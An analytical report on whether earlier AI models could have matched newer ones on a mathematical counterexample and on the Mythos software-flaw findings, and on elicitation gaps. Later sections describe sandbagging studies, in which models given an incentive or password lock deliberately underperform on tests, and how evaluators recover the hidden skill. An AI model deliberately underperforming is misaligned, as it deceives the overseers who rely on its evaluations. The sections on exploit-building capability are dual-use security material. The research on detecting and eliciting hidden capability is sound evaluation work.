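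The Jacobian conjecture is a good candidate for a retest because its counterexample is easy to check and fits in a single social media post. The conjecture held that a function built from polynomials is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that his function in three dimensions has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

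minimaxir (2026) showed the formula to several language models, which recognised it as a counterexample. The models showed little suspicion that a random person had found it, so minimaxir tried again, this time explaining that a cat had jumped on the keyboard and the equation had popped up. The prompt also listed the determinant and three points that land on the same output. The models reached similar conclusions, with some added snark. This was a test of whether models could check a counterexample, and it gives no evidence that they could have found one.

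Nobody appears to have published a retest in which an earlier model had to find the Jacobian counterexample itself. The answers would be easy to grade, since a computer can calculate the determinant and compare the outputs. But an earlier model might still fail on any budget the testers could afford. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a commentator who thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the formula, which suggests that Fable 5 narrowed the search in a way an older model might not manage.

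On August 1, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), it used an internal version of Astra and spent less than $2,000 on each problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Giving Sol one attempt at each of the ten, with a limit of $2,000 per problem, would cost at most $20,000. Nobody seems to have published such a retest.

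## The Mythos software flaws: were they within reach of earlier models?

Hardly anyone has retested earlier models on the mathematical results, but several security companies have retested them on the software flaws that Anthropic showcased when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The first retest appeared within two days. The companies reached different conclusions, partly because they tested different skills.

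An attacker has to find a possible flaw in a program, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and then build an exploit for it. A model could be good at one of these skills and poor at the others.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported strong results for Mythos in all three. It found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, including the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in another operating system, FreeBSD. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of its reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating for 89 percent of them. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos also built an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gives an attacker complete control of the server.

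More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld their details. Outsiders could test earlier models only on the few examples Anthropic had chosen to publish, which may not be typical.

### Finding a flaw in an isolated function

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, published the first retest. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight models the one function (a named block of code that does one job) that contains the FreeBSD flaw. He added some context, such as which data arrives from the network. Each model answered a single prompt and had no tools.

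All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, costs $0.11 per million tokens, and anyone can download its parameters and run it. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, Fort graded each model on how much of the explanation it recovered. After an outsider pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran most of the models on that version too.

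| Model | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Runs that judged the repaired FreeBSD code safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | – |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b did well throughout. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the flawed OpenBSD code robust.

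The last column makes the perfect score on FreeBSD weaker evidence. In the repeat runs, the models raised an alarm all 20 times on the flawed function and 13 times out of 19 on the repaired one. An alarm from these models therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by only about 1.5. The repaired function is an unusually hard test because it differs from the flawed one by a single check, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But a model that calls most suspicious-looking code dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight, so the score alone doesn't show that all eight models understood the flaw.

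Fort says that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve when searching a whole codebase, and that Mythos is almost certainly very capable. People who cited the test often left that out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), also points out that the OpenBSD prompt contained a strong hint. The prompt included an instruction to consider how the code compares numbers that have wrapped around past their maximum, which is the hardest part of the flaw to spot.

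### From a function to a whole file

If the models succeeded mainly because they were pointed to the right function, the same models should do much worse when they have more code to read. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. This is closer to what Anthropic did, because each copy of Mythos had one file to concentrate on. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each had eight attempts per file.

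The earlier models nearly always failed. They named the right function as their main finding in one of 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file and in two attempts on the FreeBSD file. They never fully explained either flaw. Opus 4.6 did mention the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after reporting a different flaw.

The better models did much better when given just the function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of how the FreeBSD flaw works in all 16 of their attempts. Semgrep divided the explanation of the OpenBSD flaw into three parts, and Opus 4.6 found two of them seven times and all three once. The penetration tester's review describes the models as mostly failing even at this easier task. That is fair only if a partial explanation counts as a failure, though one would often be enough to send an expert to the right place.

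The models usually missed the part about numbers wrapping around, which only four of the 40 attempts on the isolated OpenBSD function included. AISLE's prompt had told its models to think about that, so its A+ for GPT-OSS-120b is weak evidence that the model would have thought of it unprompted.

A third company, Vidoc Security, got a very different result from one of the models Semgrep tested. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also starts from the whole file. In Vidoc's harness, the model first divides the file into chunks. A separate copy of the model then examines each chunk and can look up other files to check suspected flaws. Vidoc tried Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on five of Anthropic's published examples.

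| Software | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (cryptography) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video) | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | partial | partial |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts and found it in all three of Vidoc's. If the success rate had been the same in both tests, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 165 times. Some of the difference may come from how the two companies graded answers, but most of it probably comes from the harness. Vidoc's result shows that Opus 4.6 could do considerably better than it did with Semgrep's simple prompt.

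Vidoc still told the models which file to open, but that hint mainly saves money for a searcher who would scan every file anyway. Scanning a file cost Vidoc less than $30. At that rate, a thousand files would cost under $30,000, not far from the nearly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD search. Scanning all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core could cost up to about $1 million, so a searcher would want to rank the files first, as Anthropic had Claude do.

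Neither Semgrep nor Vidoc could run Mythos for comparison, and Anthropic hasn't said how often Mythos missed the OpenBSD flaw when it looked at the right file. So Opus 4.6 might be as good as Mythos on that file, or better. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, doesn't say how many false alarms its harness would raise in files without flaws, and in a real search that number could matter more than the detection rate.

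### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose one function in 10,000 contains a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed function, but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, would raise about 500 false alarms for each real flaw it finds.

In general,

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of functions that have a flaw, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. AISLE's first test measured d. It said nothing about f until Fort tried the repaired code. The table keeps b at one in 10,000.

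| Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | Alarms to read per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 501 |
| 50% | 5% | 1,001 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 51 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 11 |

Someone searching a whole operating system would much rather have the model in the last row, which misses half the flaws, than the one in the first row, which misses none. If an expert needs an hour to check each alarm, finding one flaw takes about three months of full-time work with the first model and a day and a half with the last.

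Asking the same model twice is a limited check against false alarms, because a model that misunderstands a piece of code tends to misunderstand it again. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b each wrongly reported the repaired FreeBSD function as flawed in every run. If a model's mistakes were independent, counting only functions flagged twice in a row would lower a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing mistakes that repeat requires a different kind of check.

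AISLE's second test, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, used a simple scanner that reads every file in a codebase without being told where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, and a second call looks for flaws. The scanner then tries to refute each finding over several rounds of review, using searches of the rest of the code.

Fort first ran six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times each. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function every time in the first test, was now right every time. The extra review seems to have made a small model much more accurate, although Fort counted only alarms about this flaw and not any others the scanner raised in the same file.

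Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, to scan the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. With the help of coding assistants, Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how severe it was. The computing for all of these experiments, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

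So a model far weaker than Mythos could find real and very old bugs in a full codebase. But Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again, and thinks it would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main system has found. AISLE also wrote the prompts with memory errors in mind, after Anthropic had shown that such errors existed. That gave the model a hint, though a much weaker one than the name of a function.

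### A single flaw in curl

The best-known evidence against Mythos comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have Mythos examine the code, and someone with access to the model ran the scan. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the scan's report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team accepted one of them as a low-severity flaw. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

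Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Erik Cabetas of Include Security told SecurityWeek that several organisations with access to Mythos had reported similarly disappointing results.

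Curl still had plenty of flaws that an AI tool could find, when few should have been left if the earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could. This counts against that explanation of the result, which would have been strong evidence that the skill already existed.

The next release, in June, fixed 18 security flaws, a record for curl. One of them dated from 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Another flaw followed in October. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) ranks it among the worst in curl in a long time, and it was the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity. It affects every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), so it was already in the code that Mythos scanned in May. The flaw was a memory error, and the Mythos report had said that the scan found none.

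A single Mythos scan therefore missed at least one serious flaw and many minor ones. This counts against the idea that Mythos finds nearly everything, but it doesn't show that earlier models would have done as well. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published flaws in curl, more than any other group or person, but several of its engineers had worked on the code for about a year, far more effort than a single scan. Some of the later discoveries may also have come from models newer than Mythos Preview.

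The Mythos scan was also part of the reason people looked harder at curl. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about the single flaw set off the wave of research that led to the record release in June. Many people who had assumed that curl had few flaws left went to check.

Curl also provides some of the best evidence on whether AI tools can judge the seriousness of the bugs they find. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 reports of security flaws. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers agreed that 41 described real problems but classed only five as security flaws and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses. The service seldom reports nonexistent bugs, but it often exaggerates the seriousness of real ones. The curl project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw,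 which makes the exaggeration look greater than it would have a year earlier.

These judgements are hard to reconcile with the 89 percent agreement on severity that Anthropic reported in April. Anthropic was paying the contractors, who reviewed reports about many different programs. Curl's maintainers know their own code and have to write every advisory themselves, so they have good reason to be strict.

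### More flaws, or more searching

Mythos found one flaw in curl, but other projects reported far more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

The timing suggests that Mythos was responsible, but other things changed in April too. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and with it up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The number of flaws found depends on the amount of searching as well as on how much each search finds:

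flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

In May, Epoch AI's count of flaws was about 3.6 times its 2025 level. Mythos could explain this if it found 3.6 times as many flaws for the same effort. But so could organisations searching 3.6 times as hard with tools no better than before, as long as the software still had plenty of flaws left. Epoch AI notes that nobody knows how much the organisations spent, so its counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI was also paying for similar work through its own programme.

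Firefox offers a partial check, because its developer, Mozilla, says which flaws Mythos found. According to the penetration tester's review, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, including 271 that Mythos found. The total was larger than for the previous 15 months combined, so Mozilla had been averaging fewer than 29 fixes a month. The 152 fixes that did not come from Mythos were still more than five times that average. Something else had therefore increased sharply too, whether the amount of searching, the use of other models or the speed at which Mozilla worked through old reports.

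The rise in good security reports also began before Mythos was announced. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dates the flood of high-quality reports to about March, and by late May they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Curl had received only one Mythos scan by then, so most of the people sending those reports must have been using other models.

A test on a fixed set of known flaws removes the effect of extra searching. In August, Semgrep ran such a test for one common type of web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws and ranked 15th out of 17. Claude Opus 4.7, which Semgrep calls a previous-generation model, found 69 percent more with the same share of false alarms.

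However, Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many types of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt about this one. It also scored Mythos's answers by a different method. The choice of harness could have affected the result a lot, since in the same report another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many of the flaws in its best harness as in its worst. One of the harnesses in the study is Semgrep's own product, which gives the company a reason to argue that harnesses matter more than models.

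XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos, came to the opposite conclusion about web flaws. According to the penetration tester's review, XBOW had models look for flaws in websites by reading only the code, and Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5. Both results could be right, since XBOW tested different flaws and used a different harness.

### Building exploits

The evidence on building exploits is much more consistent. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a score expected around November.

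For a while, many people argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. This was partly because some testers had evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through its development. That version scored close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since both scored near the maximum.

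Harder benchmarks then showed a wide gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to the penetration tester's review, Mythos achieved the most severe result on 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 on one or two. GPT-5.5 is far cheaper to run, so the gap would be narrower with equal budgets. But GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Mythos was announced, so even a tie would have shown only that OpenAI was close behind, not what earlier models could do.

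The most useful comparison for the Mythos software flaws is by Carlini and colleagues, because it measures finding and exploiting flaws in the same test. They ran Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as either older model. In the most severe category, where the attacker takes complete control of what the program does next, Mythos succeeded on ten programs and the older models on none.

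Ten results for Mythos against none for Opus 4.6 is a small sample, but it rules out equal ability. If Opus 4.6 had been a third as good as Mythos at this, it would have produced about three such results on average, and none only 4 percent of the time. A much lower rate, say one-tenth of Mythos's, is entirely possible. This fits the Firefox tests, where Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit and Mythos usually did.

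None of the three companies that retested earlier models tried to build an exploit. AISLE came closest by telling seven of the models it tested which of FreeBSD's usual defences were missing and asking how an attacker might proceed. All seven gave plausible answers, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to get around the main obstacle, and AISLE didn't run any of their alternatives. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that both AISLE and Vidoc leave open the possibility that Mythos has a real advantage in building exploits.

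An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already helped to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an independent research company got a working exploit from it with a person guiding it. In this case, Mythos added the ability to work without that guidance. This matters a great deal for safety because few people can guide a model through such a task, and Anthropic says that some of its engineers with no security training got complete exploits from Mythos overnight.

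Mythos found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Its only successful kernel attacks required an existing account on the machine.

### Which skills earlier models had

Earlier models could already find flaws like the ones Anthropic showcased. Opus 4.6 found three of the five that Vidoc tried, including the subtle one in OpenBSD, when given only the right file and a sensible harness. Earlier models probably found fewer flaws per attempt than Mythos does, since Opus 4.6 caused less than half as many crashes in Anthropic's test. It is unknown whether they also found fewer per dollar. In its pricing comparison, AISLE assumes that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. At that price, a twofold advantage per attempt wouldn't pay for itself unless Mythos also used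 far fewer tokens or saved a lot of human reviewing.

Mythos was clearly better than its predecessors at building exploits without help. Opus 4.6 had some of this ability, since it produced two Firefox exploits and, with guidance, an attack on FreeBSD. But Anthropic described its success rate as close to zero, and no retest has found a higher one. A better harness might raise the rate, particularly one that breaks the work into steps and checks each of them, as Vidoc's did for finding flaws.

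We don't yet know how much better Mythos is than earlier models at judging whether a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is its main advantage in finding flaws, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to prove that a flaw exists. That is plausible, and it would matter a lot given how many false alarms a scan can produce. Both Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare, which had access through Glasswing, noticed that Mythos produced few false alarms. But four of the five flaws that Mythos reported as confirmed in curl didn't hold up, and nobody has published false-alarm rates for Mythos and an earlier model on the same ordinary code. Even a small test could help. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos each scanned the same thousand files, and the maintainers graded the reports without knowing which model had written them, a difference between 50 false alarms and five would be clear.

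## How much more can be drawn out of a fixed model

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at finding the OpenBSD flaw when run in Vidoc's harness than when given Semgrep's simple prompt. Evaluators call this an elicitation gap, the difference between how a model performs in a first test and how it performs in the best setup anyone has found. A measured gap is a minimum, since a better setup may exist.

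Testers can change the wording of the prompt, improve the harness, allow more test-time compute or train the model a little further. Each can produce large gains, but the gains vary a great deal between models.

### Wording

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that if no single line is the only link between two parts of a graph, one can choose loops in the graph so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

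OpenAI published its instructions to the model as *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI told the model to share the work among as many as 64 agents, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour, so the model didn't take the eight hours literally, unless one adds up all the agents' time.

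Nobody appears to have reported a run without the encouragement, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Sol might have found the proof just as often with 64 agents and no encouragement. If the encouragement raised the success rate from 20 to 80 percent, ten runs with it and ten without would probably be enough to show the difference.

The effect of wording is easier to measure on exam questions, as it was in 2022 with "Let's think step by step". In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave an open model, Qwen3-32B, an incentive to answer wrongly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model got 27 percent right, about the same as guessing. When the prompt included five correctly answered questions, it got 73 percent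 right.

### Harness

The best recent measurements of how much a harness affects a model's performance come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's model the same minimal interface. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent with this interface, although it had completed a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of Sol's difficulty with the benchmark to memory. After every move, the standard harness threw away Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's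 score on the public games tripled, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for the next model, using non-public games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure for the standard setup.

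| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so hints don't explain the gain. A bigger budget doesn't either, since GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in the adapted harness and $26,000 in the standard one.

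These figures also show that most of the improvement between July and September came from the model. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8 percent and GPT-6 at almost 100, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for building its launch on the higher figure. But Astra in the worse harness still beat Sol in the better one by 24 points, even though Sol was tested on the public games, where it scores higher.

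Another result suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 5, also from July, has an official score of 30 percent, but Strands Agents reports that it scored 99.95 percent with the company's own open-source harness. The company ran the test itself, possibly on different games, so the two scores may not be comparable. If the result holds on ARC Prize's games, a model from July could already do what the leaderboard first showed in September. Rerunning GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4 percent in the standard harness, would be even more interesting.

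ARC Prize defends its standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep. That is reasonable to test, but it adds a second skill, deciding what to write down, and a model that is good at working out the rules of a game can still be bad at taking notes.

### Test-time compute

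ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

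In the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. It also cut the total cost by about a third, presumably because more reasoning about each move meant fewer wasted moves. But the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none, so a tester who tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning doesn't help.

In the adapted harness, effort made almost no difference, because the scores were already near the maximum. The gains from different methods therefore can't just be added together. Better memory and more thinking may fix the same failures, in which case a tester who already has one gets little from the other.

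A more drastic test is to stop a model from writing out any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this with 14 models on 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a Redwood Research project. They estimated each model's time horizon, the measure METR uses for software tasks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take a person about three minutes.

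That length has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. An earlier analysis of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for models using written reasoning. If both trends hold, the ratio between the two lengths doubles about once a year. This is a rough estimate, because the tasks differ and the 95 percent interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues find that the trends separated after GPT-4, because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. A tester who switches off written reasoning will miss much of what recent models can do.

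Their three minutes may itself be too low, because a reasoning model forced to reply at once is in an unfamiliar situation.

### Light further training

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can be recovered by training only a few of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

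Models of this kind have billions of parameters. If each parameter is 32 bits, a hundred of them hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. That is far too little to store a skill such as solving word problems, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the parameters that training didn't change. However, some of the improvement may come from formatting rather than skill. A base model may lose marks because it doesn't give its answer in the form the test requires, and a handful of examples can fix that.

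### Putting the gains in one currency

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the better prompt, tool or harness. If a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in training compute, a harness that adds seven points is worth a factor of 10^0.7, or about five.

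Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. Matching the gains from most of them would have taken more than five times as much training compute, and for some, more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier.

The unit works only if scores rise steadily with compute, and on ARC-AGI-3 they didn't. The adapted harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. Between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September, the score in the standard harness rose by 55 points in 55 days. At that pace, the 37-point gain equals about five weeks of progress. But the score rose by only 7.6 points in the 76 days between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and at that pace the same gain equals about a year.

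### Experiments in which researchers know the answer

Researchers hide a skill in a model and test whether their methods can draw it out. This helps them learn whether a failure comes from a missing skill or a weak method.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. In programming, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

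On tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical solutions, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. But MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because the letter of a correct option carries much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations in one subject also recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

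The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its hidden ability, however many examples it was trained on. Reinforcement learning could often recover the skill without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a right answer for the training to reward. On hard mathematics problems, a model locked to very weak performance gave too few right answers for this to work.

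Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the problem harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by including "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts the internal processing that would lead to a good answer. An ordinary password lock only teaches the model to give bad answers. Niyigaba and colleagues tested several methods on both kinds of locked model, and on models that had only received an incentive to answer wrongly. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right. "Opening words" means that the tester writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The last two rows come from a separate evaluation, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

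| Model and how its skill was hidden | First test | Five examples in the prompt | Opening words | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, incentive to fail | 27 | 73 | 68 | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, incentive to fail | 17 | 20 | 28 | 74 |
| Mistral-24B, incentive to fail | 24 | 16 | 31 | 65 |
| Mistral base, password | – | 58 | 57 | 39 |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | – | 27 | 61 | 55 |

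A tester who relied on five examples would have found the skill in Qwen and the password-locked model, but reported scores close to guessing for the other three. Light fine-tuning recovered a good deal of the skill in four of the five cases but did worst on the password-locked model, where a better prompt was enough. A tester who tried all three methods and kept the best result would have reached at least 58 percent in every case.

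The results of fine-tuning on a few examples also depend heavily on chance. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen's parameters in five trials, the MMLU score averaged 64 percent, with a spread of about 19 points either way. A tester who ran only one trial could have gotten a low score and concluded that the model lacked the skill.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it usually is, because someone trained the locked model to perform the task well and then hid the skill behind a simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a skill nobody has deliberately trained may be less prominent in the model and harder to reach. They also trained small models with the lock from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. But these models had also seen the correct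 behaviour many times in training, whereas no model had seen a disproof of the unit distance conjecture before one wrote it.

### Latent or taught

People disagree about whether a model that can do a task only after seeing ten examples had the capability before it saw them. Some say it did, because ten examples are too few to teach a whole skill. Others say the model may simply have learned quickly, as a Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese in a few months without having spoken it before.

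Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to settle this by measuring how much information a model takes from the examples. They show the model each training example in turn and record its loss before it learns from that example. Loss is the measure of bad prediction introduced earlier, here counted in bits. From each value they subtract the loss of the finished model on new examples, and they add up the differences:

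EDL = Σ (loss on each example before learning from it − final loss on new examples)

EDL stands for excess description length. A low value means that the model became good almost at once.

Suppose two models start out guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of two bits per question, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits by the end of 100 training examples. The first model gets there after one example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves at a steady rate over all 100 examples, so its EDL is about 90 bits. Tests before and after training would show no difference between them, even though the second model had to take in 50 times as much information.

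One example can greatly improve a model's performance when the model only needs to learn which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" all correctly answer the question "What is 2 + 2?" A single example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. A model that can't add would learn the form of the answer from that example but nothing about addition.

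To test the measure, the researchers taught a model multiplication in one notation, then trained it on a related task that had previously looked like new learning. As expected, the task now looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds were 10 to 100 times lower. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, so that there was nothing to learn, the EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* extends the approach to reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, and finds that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information than elicitation to reach comparable performance.

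But the multiplication experiment also supports the other side. The model had learned to multiply, not to do the second task, yet the second task then counted as something to elicit under the measure. So a low EDL may mean that the model already had the whole skill, or that it had most of the parts and quickly learned to combine them, as with the Spanish speaker. For a hard research problem, combining known parts may be the entire achievement.

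The result also depends on the training method, since an inefficient one makes any skill look harder to learn. The theory covers training on examples but not reinforcement learning. Applying the theory also requires similar tasks, some to train on and some to test on, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 was already close to disproving a particular conjecture, though it could show whether the model needs much training to start looking for counterexamples to conjectures.

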